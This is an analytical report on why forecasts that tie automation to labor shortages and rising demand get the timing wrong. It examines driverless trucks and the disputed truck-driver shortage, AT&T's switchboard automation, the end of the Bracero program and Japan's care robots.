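# Why forecasts of automation based on labor shortages and growing demand have often been wrong about timing

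## The argument and its premises

Forecasts of automation are predictions that machines will take over work people now do, and many include a date. Some forecasters base the date on the labor market. They argue that because employers cannot find enough workers and demand for the work keeps growing, firms will soon buy machines instead. Part of this argument is ordinary economics, but it has often been wrong about timing. Truck driving is the plainest example of the reasoning.

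In May 2016 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had helped lead Google's work on self-driving cars, introduced Otto, a San Francisco startup that proposed to fit existing trucks with sensors and software so that they could steer themselves on American highways. The driver would nap in the back of the cab or do other work, then take the wheel again in cities. *Startup wants to put self-driving big rigs on US highways* (Liedtke, 2016) reported that Otto offered the technology as a remedy for a shortage of drivers. The American Trucking Associations, the industry's trade group, put that shortage at 47,500 in 2015 and projected that it would reach nearly 175,000 by 2024. Trucks carried 70 percent of American cargo, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Googlers Tackle Self-Driving Trucks With New Start-Up*, and growing consumer demand would push that share higher.

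People were suggesting that driverless trucks would end the driver shortage a year before Otto made the same pitch. Lockridge's *Can Autonomous Trucks Solve the Driver Shortage?* (2015) noted such comments in response to pictures of a driver reading a tablet while a Mercedes truck steered itself down an unopened stretch of autobahn. The industry still makes the argument. Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), a one-page brief from a developer of such trucks, cites a possible shortage of 160,000 drivers by 2030 and a rise in freight from 11.27 billion tons in 2024 to 13.99 billion in 2035.

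In this report, the market-driver argument is the inference that machines will take over a job by a certain date because labor is scarce or costly, or because demand for the job's output is growing. It needs five premises. The section named in brackets for each premise describes a case that tests it.

1. Workers are scarce, and demand for their work is growing. (*Whether the shortage of truck drivers was real*)
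2. Scarcity makes automation pay, and so brings it forward. (*When scarce labor does speed up automation*)
3. A machine that can do the core task is ready for use. (*Driverless trucks and the gap between a demonstration and safe service*)
4. A machine that does the core task replaces the job. (*Radiology and the difference between a task and a job*)
5. The effect appears as fewer workers, and soon. (*Machine translation and falling pay for translators*)

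In premise 1, a labor shortage means that employers want more workers at the going wage than are willing to work for it. The conclusion depends on all five premises, but forecasters may be tempted to rely on premise 1 because trade groups publish shortage figures that make it easy to document. A forecaster who gave each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would have to put the chance that all five are true at about 33 percent.

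Levandowski's claims in 2016 fell well short of the full argument. Otto had set no timetable, and its trucks still needed a person in town, so automating highway driving would not automate the whole job. The economists Costello and Suarez (2015), whose *Truck Driver Shortage Analysis 2015* supplied the shortage figures, were more cautious still. They listed autonomous trucks last among the possible remedies, after higher pay, more time at home and a lower minimum age for drivers. They expected such trucks "well beyond the dates of this report", whose projections ran to 2024, and told carriers not to count on them "for some time". Their report therefore supports premise 1 but casts doubt on premise 3.

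Premises 1 and 5 are also in tension. If fleets are short of 175,000 drivers, the first 175,000 driverless trucks cover unfilled jobs and put nobody out of work. Torc relies on this when it tells drivers that automation will "augment and improve, not replace" the workforce. A shortage is therefore a reason to expect automation without layoffs for a while. How long that lasts depends on the size of the shortage relative to the fleet being automated. Costello and Suarez counted at most 800,000 long-haul tractor-trailers, so a shortfall of 175,000 would equal a little over a fifth of that fleet, whereas Otto hoped eventually to retrofit every truck in the country, more than 4.7 million of them.

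Automation can also relieve a shortage without replacing any drivers. Truck makers told Lockridge that their systems would make the job less tiring and more attractive to young recruits. Freightliner, which had just unveiled a truck that could keep its lane and following distance on its own, had no interest in building a driverless one.

### Capability, adoption and displacement

Much of the trouble with these forecasts comes from running together events that happen at different times.

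A *task* is one activity, such as driving a truck on a highway. A *job* is the set of tasks an employer pays one worker to do. A trucker's job also includes city driving, inspections, paperwork and work at the loading dock.

*Capability* is what a machine can do in a test or demonstration, and *reliability* is how rarely it fails in ordinary use, including on unusual and difficult cases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two differ in more than degree. It studies AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. Suppose one machine succeeds nine times in ten at every task, while another always succeeds at nine-tenths of the tasks and always fails at the rest. Both score 90 percent on an ordinary test. One of the study's measures, consistency of outcome, is the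 average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated tries at a task that succeed. The erratic machine gets 0.64 and the steady one gets 1. An employer can plan around the steady machine by keeping people for the tasks it cannot do, but needs somebody to check everything the erratic one does.

Rabanser and colleagues also grade how well a system performs when conditions change, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. Damage matters most in transport. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and no demonstration flight could show that an aircraft meets that standard. For a similar reason, Steven Shladover, who worked on automated driving at the University of California, told Liedtke that Otto's goal was probably decades away. He thought a truck could hold a lane, but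 doubted that anyone could soon convince regulators that it would do so at highway speed, with 80,000 pounds of cargo, without a catastrophic accident.

*Adoption* is a firm's first paid, routine use of a technology, and *diffusion* is the technology's spread from the first users to most of those who could use it. *Displacement* occurs when automation reduces the number of workers, their pay or their hours.

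The telephone switchboard shows how long automation can take after a machine is invented. Operators once connected calls by hand, and at one time they made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, the largest American company for most of the twentieth century. Inventors had a mechanical switch in the 1880s, but AT&T began to automate only in the late 1910s, and the whole change took nearly a century, according to Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Connecting a call was a narrow task, but nearly every other activity in the business had grown up around the operators, so the company had to adapt itself and the machine to each other before the switch was useful. Even then, the switch was profitable only in larger markets. Growing demand did help, consistent with premise 2, but city by city and over decades.

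Diffusion and displacement came even later. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T brought mechanical switching to over half of the American network, as Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) recount in *Answering the Call of Automation*, and most operators' jobs disappeared where it arrived. A decade later, the operators who had been working there were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. Feigenbaum and Gross found that overall employment did not fall among the young women who came after them, because growth in clerical and service jobs made up for the loss.

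Someone who said in 1890 that a machine could connect telephone calls would have been right, but someone who inferred from this that AT&T's operators would be gone by 1910 would have been wrong. Someone who predicted in 1920 that most operators' jobs would disappear, causing lasting unemployment among young women, would have been right about the job losses but wrong about the lasting unemployment.

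Recent forecasts about AI show a similar split. An analysis published by Coefficient Giving found that participants in a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests of capability. They overestimated progress on other measures, including computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

### Forecasts from capability, from savings and from scarcity

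The market-driver argument has two close relatives, and people who collect failed predictions tend to put all three in one pile.

Forecasts based on capability predict that people will stop doing a job because machines will soon be able to do it. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known example in 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. He based this prediction on technical progress, not on a shortage of workers. It was also narrower than people tend to remember. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI predictions to their sources, points out that Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, meaning those where machines would outperform them by the least. Simon's examples included operating earth-moving equipment and providing face-to-face services. He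 had therefore already distinguished what machines could do from what employers would use them for.

Forecasts based on cost savings compare the price of a machine with the wages it saves. Otto made such a forecast too. Fortune (2016) reported that its kit cost $30,000 and fitted trucks built after 2013, and driver pay made up 34 percent of the cost of running a truck for a mile, by the figures that Costello and Suarez used. This reasoning does not depend on a labor shortage, but it does require the machine to remove the driver's wage. Otto's first version did not, because the driver stayed on board. A fleet would gain only if the truck could keep moving while the driver rested, and that depended on the rules that limit drivers' hours. According to Lockridge, Daimler's officials were hoping in 2015 that regulators would relax them.

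Forecasts based on labor shortages or growing demand are the market-driver argument proper. When a shortage works by raising wages, the argument becomes the one from savings, with a rising wage. A projection of a severe shortage by 2024 gives a date when a machine will be needed, but not when engineers will finish one, though it is natural to picture both happening at about the same time. IEEE Spectrum's article on Otto accurately called the thin supply of long-haul drivers an incentive. An incentive can draw money and talent to a problem, and how much time that saves depends on how hard the problem is.

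The distinction matters because different events refute each kind of forecast. A recession that ends a labor shortage undermines a scarcity forecast but not a capability forecast, while repeated safety test failures do the reverse.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast counts as evidence about the argument only if it predicts a measurable outcome by a stated date. If the outcome doesn't appear on time, it must also be possible to work out which premise failed.

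Many forecasts are worded too vaguely to score. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* contrasts a 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 with a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The mileage prediction can be checked directly, but scoring the weather prediction requires first deciding how accurate "reliable" is. Wording can also decide the result. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, counted a prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 as fulfilled and a prediction that they would be commonplace by then as unfulfilled. The first prediction concerns capability and the second concerns diffusion, but a hurried reader could mistake them for the same forecast.

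Mullins also counted near misses as successes, allowing a margin of 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted date. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000 counted as a success if it came between 1997 and 2003.

By these standards, Otto's launch in May 2016 produced no forecast to score, because it came with no date. In March 2017, Otto's cofounder Lior Ron told a conference that driverless trucks would routinely cruise American freeways within ten years, as Vanian (2017) reported in *In 10 Years, Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Trucking, Says Otto Exec*. The forecast is therefore due in March 2027, and the 30 percent margin gives a window from 2024 to 2030. "Routinely" is loose, but a fair reading would be regular paid service without a driver on several long routes. The forecast is about adoption, and perhaps some diffusion, rather than displacement. Ron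 expected AI to be a "co-pilot" for the foreseeable future and said that the "nature of the jobs will shift" toward city driving. He mentioned the shortage of people who wanted the work, but he did not predict mass unemployment among truckers, so its absence would not make the forecast wrong.

A missed date shows that at least one of the five premises was false, but it is harder to find out which one, and the remedy depends on the answer. If there was never a shortage, the forecaster needed better labor data. If the machine worked in demonstrations but not in rain, at night or around roadworks, the forecaster mistook capability for reliability, and better labor data would not have helped. A forecast can also come true by luck, when the effects of a false premise and a late machine cancel out.

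Famous failed forecasts are a poor sample, because people repeat them for having failed and sometimes embellish them. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Muehlhauser records that Minsky denied saying it. Trucks, radiology and translation can show how such forecasts go wrong, but a systematic sample is a better guide to how often they do. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasters overestimated the wait for a technology as often as they underestimated it, and that they were more accurate about computers and robots than about other technologies. Mullins analyzed 423 long-range forecasts, on subjects from population to energy, and also found no bias toward dates that were too early or too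 late.

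## Whether the shortage of truck drivers was real

The case for a shortage of truck drivers rests largely on estimates from the American Trucking Associations (ATA), including its warning that the shortage could approach 175,000 drivers by 2024. Labor economists who looked for that shortage mostly found instead a labor market that tightens and loosens with the freight business, and one group of companies that loses drivers almost as fast as it hires them.

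### What counts as a shortage

Employers often say they are short of workers when they cannot hire as many as they would like. To an economist, a shortage exists only at a particular wage. *When Is High Turnover Cheaper?* (Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues, 2023) uses supply and demand to explain how a shortage begins and ends in trucking. Suppose 100,000 people will drive for $25 an hour, and a freight boom raises the number of drivers firms want at that wage to 110,000. Firms are then short 10,000 drivers. If pay rises to $27, perhaps 4,000 more people take up driving and firms want 6,000 fewer drivers, so the shortage ends with 104,000 people driving. If the boom ended instead, the shortage would end with pay still at $25.

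A shortage therefore lasts only if something stops pay from rising or stops workers from responding. No American law caps drivers' pay. Long training can delay the response, as it does for nurses and engineers, but a full-time course for a tractor-trailer license takes only six or seven weeks. In 2022 the course cost about $6,000 at a Minnesota community college. Burks and colleagues therefore expect driver shortages to last months rather than years. The economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron described an exception in 1959. If demand keeps growing and supply keeps lagging behind it, the shortage can last as long as demand grows.

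Nobody can observe supply and demand directly, and the federal government does not publish job vacancies by occupation, so economists look for indirect signs of a shortage. In a classic 1957 test, David Blank and George Stigler examined the belief that the United States had too few engineers. They reasoned that employers who are short of one kind of worker will bid against each other, so pay in that occupation should rise relative to pay in comparable ones. But engineers' pay had fallen since 1939 relative to that of doctors, dentists, lawyers and manufacturing workers, according to the summary in the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*.

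Checking whether pay is rising can miss a shortage of truck drivers if employers hold pay down and leave jobs empty. Rising pay is still the most important sign for forecasting automation, because employers who automate would save the drivers' wages.

### How the ATA arrived at its figures

Costello and Suarez calculated the shortage rather than surveying trucking companies, because a survey could count the same need twice. If two companies each wanted ten more drivers to haul the same customer's freight, a survey would record a shortage of 20 when ten drivers would be enough. To estimate demand, they counted the drivers of heavy tractor-trailers and projected that number forward using the industry's expected growth. To estimate supply, they used Census Bureau data on employment and on the age and sex of the labor force.

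The consultancy Global Insight described the approach more fully in the ATA's 2005 study. It estimated how likely people in each demographic group were to drive trucks, then applied those rates to the projected size of each group. This method projects a growing shortage as the workforce ages. The median age of long-haul drivers was 49 in 2015, compared with 42 for all American workers. Costello and Suarez calculated that the industry would need 890,000 new drivers within ten years, 45 percent of them to replace retirees.

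The calculation leaves out wages. It estimates how many drivers firms would want and how many people would drive if current patterns continued (the 10,000 in the example above). It cannot show how many more people would drive for $27, so it cannot show whether higher pay would close the gap. Costello and Suarez acknowledged this, and called higher pay the natural reaction of a market to any shortage. They meant their figure for 2024 as a warning of what could happen if nothing changed, and wrote, "We are not saying that the shortage will reach that level".

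In 2005 Global Insight projected a shortage of 111,000 drivers in 2014 "in the absence of substantial market adjustments". The market did adjust, with Burks and colleagues reporting that truckload pay rose in 2014 and that carriers recruited more people from groups that had supplied few drivers before. Costello and Suarez estimated the 2014 shortage at 38,000.

### Pay and job changes

Stephen Burks, an economist at the University of Minnesota Morris, and Kristen Monaco, then at the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, used two large federal surveys to study whether truck drivers respond to pay as other workers do. They reported their results in *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?* (2018), and the bureau's journal published a shorter version in March 2019.

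In the survey of employers, drivers of heavy trucks earned more than other blue-collar workers every year from 2003 to 2016. Their premium fell from 10 percent to 6 percent over that period, whereas a shortage by Blank and Stigler's test would require it to grow. The survey of households, which covered 2003 to 2017, recorded the occupations of the same people a year apart. Drivers' unemployment averaged 5.5 percent, against 8.1 percent for blue-collar men in general. Among men who changed occupation, those who could expect to earn more by driving had roughly 30 percent higher odds of becoming drivers. Burks and Monaco concluded that the market was tight but worked about as well as other blue-collar labor markets.

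The American Trucking Associations, a trade group, objected at once. In its *ATA Statement on Flaws in Bureau of Labor Statistics’ Driver Shortage Article* (2019), its chief economist, Bob Costello, said that the shortage was in one segment, long-distance truckload, where companies haul full trailers for other firms, often across several states. He pointed out that the data could not separate these drivers from the rest. The objection was fair, and Burks and Monaco had made the same point. They estimated that the segment employed between a sixth and a quarter of heavy-truck drivers, few enough that a real shortage there could fail to show up in the average. The segment also mattered most for automation, since Otto wanted to automate long highway runs.

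### High turnover as a way to save money

Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues therefore examined long-distance truckload freight. No federal series covers the pay of its drivers alone, so they compared the hourly earnings of all employees in the segment with those in home building, a common alternative for people who might drive trucks. Home-building employees had earned more since the series began in 2006, and in a broader series their lead began in about 2000. The gap nearly closed in 2011 and 2012, then reopened. Freight prices rose and fell in cycles, without the sustained rise expected in the kind of shortage Arrow and Capron described. Both measures are proxies, since the pay figures include office staff and managers, but neither points to a lasting shortage.

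Large truckload carriers nevertheless have a serious hiring problem. From 1996 to early 2023, their annual driver turnover averaged 92.7 percent. At that rate, a company with 100 drivers had to hire about 93 people a year to keep the same number of drivers. Turnover averaged about 12 percent among long-distance drivers at less-than-truckload carriers, which combine small shipments and run between their own terminals. Even in early 2010, when blue-collar jobs were very scarce, annual turnover at large truckload carriers was 39 percent. Truckload drivers go wherever the next load is, so they rarely know when they will be home, and because most earn by the mile, their pay varies from week to week.

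Burks and colleagues built a model to explain why carriers put up with this. A carrier in the model chooses how many loads to give each driver in a month, *n*, and how much to pay per load, *W*. Drivers want enough loads to earn a good income but not so many that they never get home, and in the model's units their ideal number is *W*/2. The share who quit is *β*(*n* − *W*/2)², where *β* measures how readily unhappy drivers leave. The carrier pays for trucks, wages and the training of replacements. If each truck needs one driver, the quit rate that minimizes total cost is

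*K* / [*T*(2*βT* − 1)]

where *K* is the cost of a truck and *T* the cost of training a driver. This is zero only if trucks are free or training is infinitely expensive. To see why, imagine a carrier whose drivers are perfectly content. Cutting pay by a dollar a load saves a dollar on every load, and drivers so close to their ideal hardly ever quit over it. The carrier gains by cutting, and goes on gaining until the cost of replacing drivers catches up with the savings.

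In 1997 J.B. Hunt, one of the largest truckload companies, raised starting pay by 35 percent and began to hire only experienced drivers. Turnover and crashes both fell by about half, but in 2002 the company cut starting pay back to near its old level. Burks and colleagues infer that keeping turnover low cost more than it saved. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Hunt was also shifting its business toward freight that travels most of the way by rail.

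The model also gives reason to doubt that automation would cure the shortage. If a truck could drive itself on the highway while the driver slept, a fleet would need fewer drivers than trucks. The carrier's costs would fall and it would employ fewer people, but it would work its trucks harder and the remaining drivers would quit more often, so managers might still report a shortage.

### The National Academies study

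In 2021 Congress ordered a study of how truck drivers' pay affects safety and retention. The resulting National Academies report, *Driver Retention and Turnover in Long-Distance Trucking* (2024), calls claims of a long-term driver shortage "spurious" in its chapter on turnover. The committee extended the pay comparison to 2024 and again found that home builders earned more per hour than drivers. It attributed Burks and Monaco's finding that drivers earn more per year to drivers' long hours. The committee drew heavily on the work of Burks and his coauthors, so its agreement with them is only partly independent. It could not check the ATA's estimates because the association does not fully publish its methods.

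The ATA answered that the committee had ignored the quality of applicants. Interstate drivers must be at least 21 and pass licensing and drug tests, and many fleets also require a clean driving record. The association said some carriers reject 90 percent of applicants, according to CCJ's *ATA contests new report questioning existence of driver shortage*. It argued that because of these requirements and the long stretches away from home, the economists' definition of a shortage does not apply to trucking.

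Few people qualify to drive trucks, and the job keeps drivers from their families, but both facts should push pay up. Driving should then pay more per hour than building houses nearby, but it pays less. Carriers that raised pay could also expect more applicants with clean records. The case for a real shortage is stronger where the law removes drivers, because higher pay cannot restore a lost license.

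### The driver market from 2015 to 2026

When the economy reopened after the pandemic shutdowns of 2020, demand for freight surged, and the ATA's estimate of the shortage reached a record 81,258 in 2021. Pay and employment rose, as they usually do when demand for labor grows. Burks and colleagues found that employment in long-distance truckload rose 11 percent between July 2020 and August 2022. FleetOwner's *As recession concerns rise driver shortage figures stall* (2022) reported that in October 2022 Costello credited rising pay with helping to bring in new drivers. The estimated shortage for 2022 was about 78,000.

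Demand for freight then slumped. Costello put the 2023 shortage at 60,000 drivers or fewer and, in October 2024, gave no exact figure for that year. Trucking Dive (2024) reported that Costello told the association's annual conference the shortage had eased "for all the wrong reasons", because demand had slowed. In an annual survey by a research group linked to the ATA, the driver shortage fell from second among the industry's concerns in 2023 to ninth in 2024, although carriers alone still ranked it third. In 2025 it dropped off the list of top concerns.

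The table compares four projections with the ATA's later estimates. The 2019 projection for 2023 comes from FreightWaves' *ATA walks back driver shortage numbers* (2023).

| Year projected | Date of projection | Projected shortage | ATA's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2005 | 111,000 | 38,000 |
| 2023 | 2019 | more than 100,000 | 60,000 or less |
| 2023 | 2022 | 64,000 | 60,000 or less |
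| 2024 | 2015 | 174,500 | no exact figure; easing |

The forecast made a year ahead was close, but those made four or more years ahead were far too high. If the shortage in 2024 was no larger than the year before, the 2015 projection was nearly three times too high. This comparison is generous to the ATA because it measures the forecasts against the ATA's own estimates. Those estimates are also calculated, as the gap between the number of drivers in the market and the "optimal" number for the volume of freight. Costello and Suarez made their figure conditional on the trend continuing, so its failure does not discredit them, though forecasters who treated it as a prediction have less of an excuse.

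Truck drivers were scarce again in 2026, but growing demand was not the main cause. In the second quarter, American freight shipments were 2.8 percent lower than a year earlier, yet the average price of a truckload booked on the spot market was 41 percent higher, according to *Freight recovery could be longest in history* (Cannon, 2026). Expensive diesel contributed to the price increase, but the main cause was a shortage of trucks with drivers. Many carriers had gone out of business in the slump, and the federal government was removing drivers. Officials had taken more than 27,000 off the road after reviving a rule that truckers must be proficient in English. New licensing rules are due to disqualify about 194,000 more over several years. These drivers hold "non-domiciled" licenses, which states issue mainly to immigrants without permanent residence.

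Jim Filter, who runs the large carrier Schneider, would not call the current situation a shortage and preferred the term "driver constrained". By the economists' tests, though, it looks more like a real shortage than most earlier claimed shortages, at least for now. *Why Hiring Truck Drivers Is Getting Harder* (Lockridge, 2026) reported in October that fleets are again competing on pay. Higher pay should attract more drivers, but perhaps slowly, because regulators have also closed hundreds of driving schools. Rising demand may now be adding to the difficulty. *Capacity crunch* (Abbott, 2026) described freight as rebounding after the longest downturn in recent memory.

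Costello and Suarez could not have anticipated any of this with the ATA's method, because they assumed that regulations would not change. Their projection failed in 2024 because freight slumped and pay had already drawn in drivers. Two years later, federal decisions made drivers scarce again. A driver shortage is therefore a weak guide to when driverless trucks will arrive. Costello and Suarez did not expect such trucks until well after 2024, so even by their own forecasts the shortage would have come before the trucks that were supposed to relieve it.

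A projected shortage is itself a forecast, so it may be wrong, and the shortage may end before the machine is ready. Using one to predict when a technology will be adopted therefore requires estimating how likely workers are to be scarce at that time, which may be ten years after a trade group projects the shortage. Sometimes there is no shortage even at the start. In 1966, for example, an American committee examining the supply of translators found no shortage.

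## When scarce labor does speed up automation

According to premise 2, a real and lasting shortage of workers makes automation profitable and so speeds it up. Economists have good evidence that this happens, but they have also found cases in which employers complained of shortages for decades and automated slowly or hardly at all.

### The break-even point

Suppose a machine costs *F* a year to own and *m* to run for each unit of output, while a person costs *w* per unit. A firm that produces *Q* units a year then pays *F* + *mQ* with the machine and *wQ* without it. The machine is cheaper when

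*Q* > *F* / (*w* − *m*)

Scarce labor raises the wage, *w*. In an invented example, equipment that drives a truck costs $40,000 a year plus $0.40 a mile, and a driver costs $0.80 a mile. The equipment costs less than a driver on any truck that covers more than 100,000 miles a year. If a shortage raises drivers' pay by 10 percent, to $0.88 a mile, that threshold falls to about 83,000 miles, so a fleet whose trucks each cover 90,000 miles a year now has a reason to buy the equipment.

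Scarce labor brings the purchase forward less when the equipment is getting cheaper quickly. If the equipment's yearly cost falls by 10 percent a year, the threshold would reach 83,000 miles in less than two years with no change in pay. If the cost falls by only 3 percent a year, the pay rise brings the purchase forward by about six years.

This assumes the machine works alone. If somebody has to ride along or stand by, that person's wage is part of *m*. The machine then costs more per mile than the driver did, so it loses money at any mileage. A pay rise doesn't help, because it raises *m* as well as *w*.

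Growing demand raises *Q* only when more work goes through the same machine. A telephone exchange spreads the cost of one switch over all its subscribers, so each new subscriber brings the switch closer to breaking even. But a trucking company that wins more freight usually buys more trucks. Each truck needs its own equipment, and the miles per truck may hardly change.

### Induced innovation

Forecasters can argue that if no suitable machine exists, scarce labor will lead someone to invent one. The British economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it, which economists call induced innovation. In 1962 the historian John Habakkuk similarly argued that technology advanced faster in nineteenth-century America than in Britain because American labor was scarce.

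Standard models of economic growth imply that scarce labor slows technical progress, since in them a larger workforce encourages it. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, worked out that scarcity encourages a technology that lowers labor's marginal product (the extra output a firm gets from one more worker) and discourages one that raises it.

Driverless trucks replace drivers, so they are worth most where drivers are hard to find. Route-planning software makes each driver more productive, and a company that sells it has fewer customers when there are fewer drivers. A forecaster who expects a shortage to speed up automation has to say whether the coming technology will replace workers or make them more productive.

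Acemoglu counts both inventing a machine and buying an existing one as technological advances. That is reasonable in a theory about the direction of change, but a grower can buy a harvester in one season, while inventing one may take decades. His condition for scarce labor to encourage such advances therefore doesn't predict how soon they will happen.

### Aging and industrial robots

The broadest evidence for premise 2 comes from factories. Middle-aged and younger people do most manual production work, so factory workers become scarcer as a population ages. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured aging as the expected change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. The number of robots per thousand industrial workers rose from 0.87 to 5.05 in the half of the countries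 that were aging faster, and from 0.40 to 1.90 in the other half.

Those figures alone cannot show that aging caused the difference. Young workers may move to countries where industry is thriving, for example, which changes the age structure. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also predicted each country's aging from its birth rates between 1950 and 1985, which robot adoption did not influence. With this method, the estimated effect was slightly larger. A rise of ten percentage points in the aging measure went with about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about 3 over the whole period. Aging alone accounted for about 35 percent of the variation among countries.

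The pattern also fits the condition in the 2010 paper. Aging countries bought more robots, automatic welding machines and numerically controlled machine tools, all of which replace production workers, but not more computers or hand-operated machine tools. The response was strongest in industries where robots could already do much of the work.

The evidence on timing is weaker. Acemoglu and Restrepo split the period at 2005 and asked whether each country installed robots faster in the years when it was aging faster. Countries generally did, by about as much as the main results would suggest, but the estimates are less certain. They also cover periods of about ten years, so a forecaster could not use them to choose between 2008 and 2012.

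A labor shortage in one country can also speed up automation in others. The same study found that fast-aging countries export more automation equipment, so factories in countries with plenty of young workers can buy machines that German or Japanese firms developed because young workers were scarce at home. Robots may lower wages and employment in the importing countries. A forecaster who looks only at the domestic labor market would miss the effect of these imports.

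### The end of the Bracero program

From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico let American growers hire Mexican farm workers, known as braceros, on contracts that typically ran from six weeks to six months. At its height the program brought in almost half a million workers a year. In 1962 the Kennedy administration made braceros much more expensive to hire by raising the wage growers had to pay them, and the Johnson administration ended the program on the last day of 1964. Officials expected American farm workers to get higher pay and more jobs.

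Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, used government archives to work out how heavily each state had relied on braceros. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm labor in 1955. Other states employed few or none. Their model implied that, if growers kept farming as before, pay would rise by about 12 percent in a typical state that relied heavily on the program. But after the program ended, farm wages rose no faster in the heavily affected states than in the others, and neither did the number of American seasonal workers.

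Machines appear to explain much of this. Tomato harvesters had been on the market since the late 1950s and roughly doubled each harvest worker's output, but few growers had bought one. When the bracero program ended, California's tomato growers adopted them at once. Ohio's growers, who had not depended on braceros, made no such shift. Cotton growers, and to some extent sugar beet growers, could also turn to machines.

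No comparable machine existed for lettuce, strawberries, asparagus and most of the other crops that braceros had picked. Clemens and colleagues followed production of nine major crops after growers lost these workers. Output of tomatoes and cotton fell modestly and soon recovered, while sugar beet output fell further and for longer. Five of the six crops without a machine had large and lasting declines in output.

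The evidence on mechanization is suggestive, and there is a rival explanation. Growers might have stopped defending the bracero program in Congress because they already had machines, in which case mechanization would have caused the program's end rather than resulted from it. Voting records do not support this explanation. Support collapsed in 1963 among representatives of states that did not use braceros, while representatives of states that relied on them kept backing the program to the end.

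This is the best case for the market-driver argument, but it also makes pay harder to use as a sign of scarcity. Once a working machine is on sale, no grower will pay people more than it costs to use the machine, which in the notation above is *m* + *F*/*Q* per unit. Wages can rise toward that cost and then level off while growers switch. Rising pay is therefore a useful sign before a machine becomes competitive, but afterwards scarcity may speed up automation without raising pay.

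### AT&T's operators

AT&T met nearly all the conditions under which the argument predicts automation. The number of calls Americans made grew about sixfold from 1902 to 1937, and company engineers complained of rising wages and too few qualified operators. The need for operators also grew faster than the number of customers, because possible connections grow with the square of the number of subscribers. An exchange area with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections. In 1930 one writer projected that AT&T would need most of the young women in American cities within a few years. The company had made the shortage worse by hiring only women who met narrow criteria.

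AT&T did not open its first dial exchange until 1919, 30 years after the mechanical switch was invented. Tests in the early 1900s had shown no worthwhile savings, and about another decade passed before the equipment could match operators for speed and accuracy. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross tested whether labor scarcity determined which cities switched to dial service first. They used the share of young women who had jobs as a rough measure of how hard operators were to find, and found that cities with a higher share did not automate sooner. City size mattered far more. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least some dial service, against 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of smaller places. The share of young women's jobs that were operator jobs had been rising quickly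 in the years before a city converted, so labor may well have felt scarce to AT&T's managers, but the pressure came from the company's own growth.

The arithmetic shows why size dominated. If the cost of manual service grows with the square of the number of subscribers, a town with a tenth as many subscribers as a city saves only a hundredth as much from automation. The break-even size becomes

*Q* = √(2*F* / (*c* − *c′*))

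where *c* and *c′* are the costs of serving each possible connection by hand and by machine. The square root also weakens the effect of wages. With the same cost ratios as in the truck example, a 10 percent rise in the cost of manual service lowers the threshold by only about 9 percent, compared with 17 percent for the truck.

Adapting the rest of the business to the switch also took time. Callers had been asking for exchanges by name, and they couldn't dial those names until AT&T put letters beside the numbers on the dial. Customers needed new telephones, new directories and lessons in using them. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, a firm loses money when it mixes manual and automatic methods in tasks that depend on each other. If that loss exceeds the saving from automating the central task, automating that task alone is unprofitable even if the machine is free. A shortage of operators could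 increase the saving, but telephones would still have to be redesigned.

AT&T may have been slow to automate because it was a regulated monopoly, but regulation also gave it some reason to invest, since regulators based its permitted prices on its costs, including the cost of new equipment. Britain's post office took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia's took from 1912 to 1991.

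### Care robots in Japan

The evidence of a labor shortage is stronger for Japan's care homes than for America's truck fleets. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japan's long-term care employers advertise about twice as many jobs per applicant as Japanese employers do on average. The government expects a shortfall of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Demand is also strong, with homes that provide permanent care about 97 percent full.

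In 2006 a senior legislator in Japan's governing party told an interviewer that the country would not need migrant care workers, because its success with robots and information technology would prevent any shortage. The state has subsidized the development of care robots since 2013 and their purchase since 2015. By the 2018 fiscal year, 36 of the 47 prefectures were offering purchase subsidies, according to VoxEU's *Robots and labour in the service sector*. The subsidies typically covered half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot.

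A survey by Japan's Welfare and Medical Service Agency, *2025年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (2026), found that 64 percent of special nursing homes still reported being short of staff, by 5.5 people on average. About 65 percent employed foreign workers.

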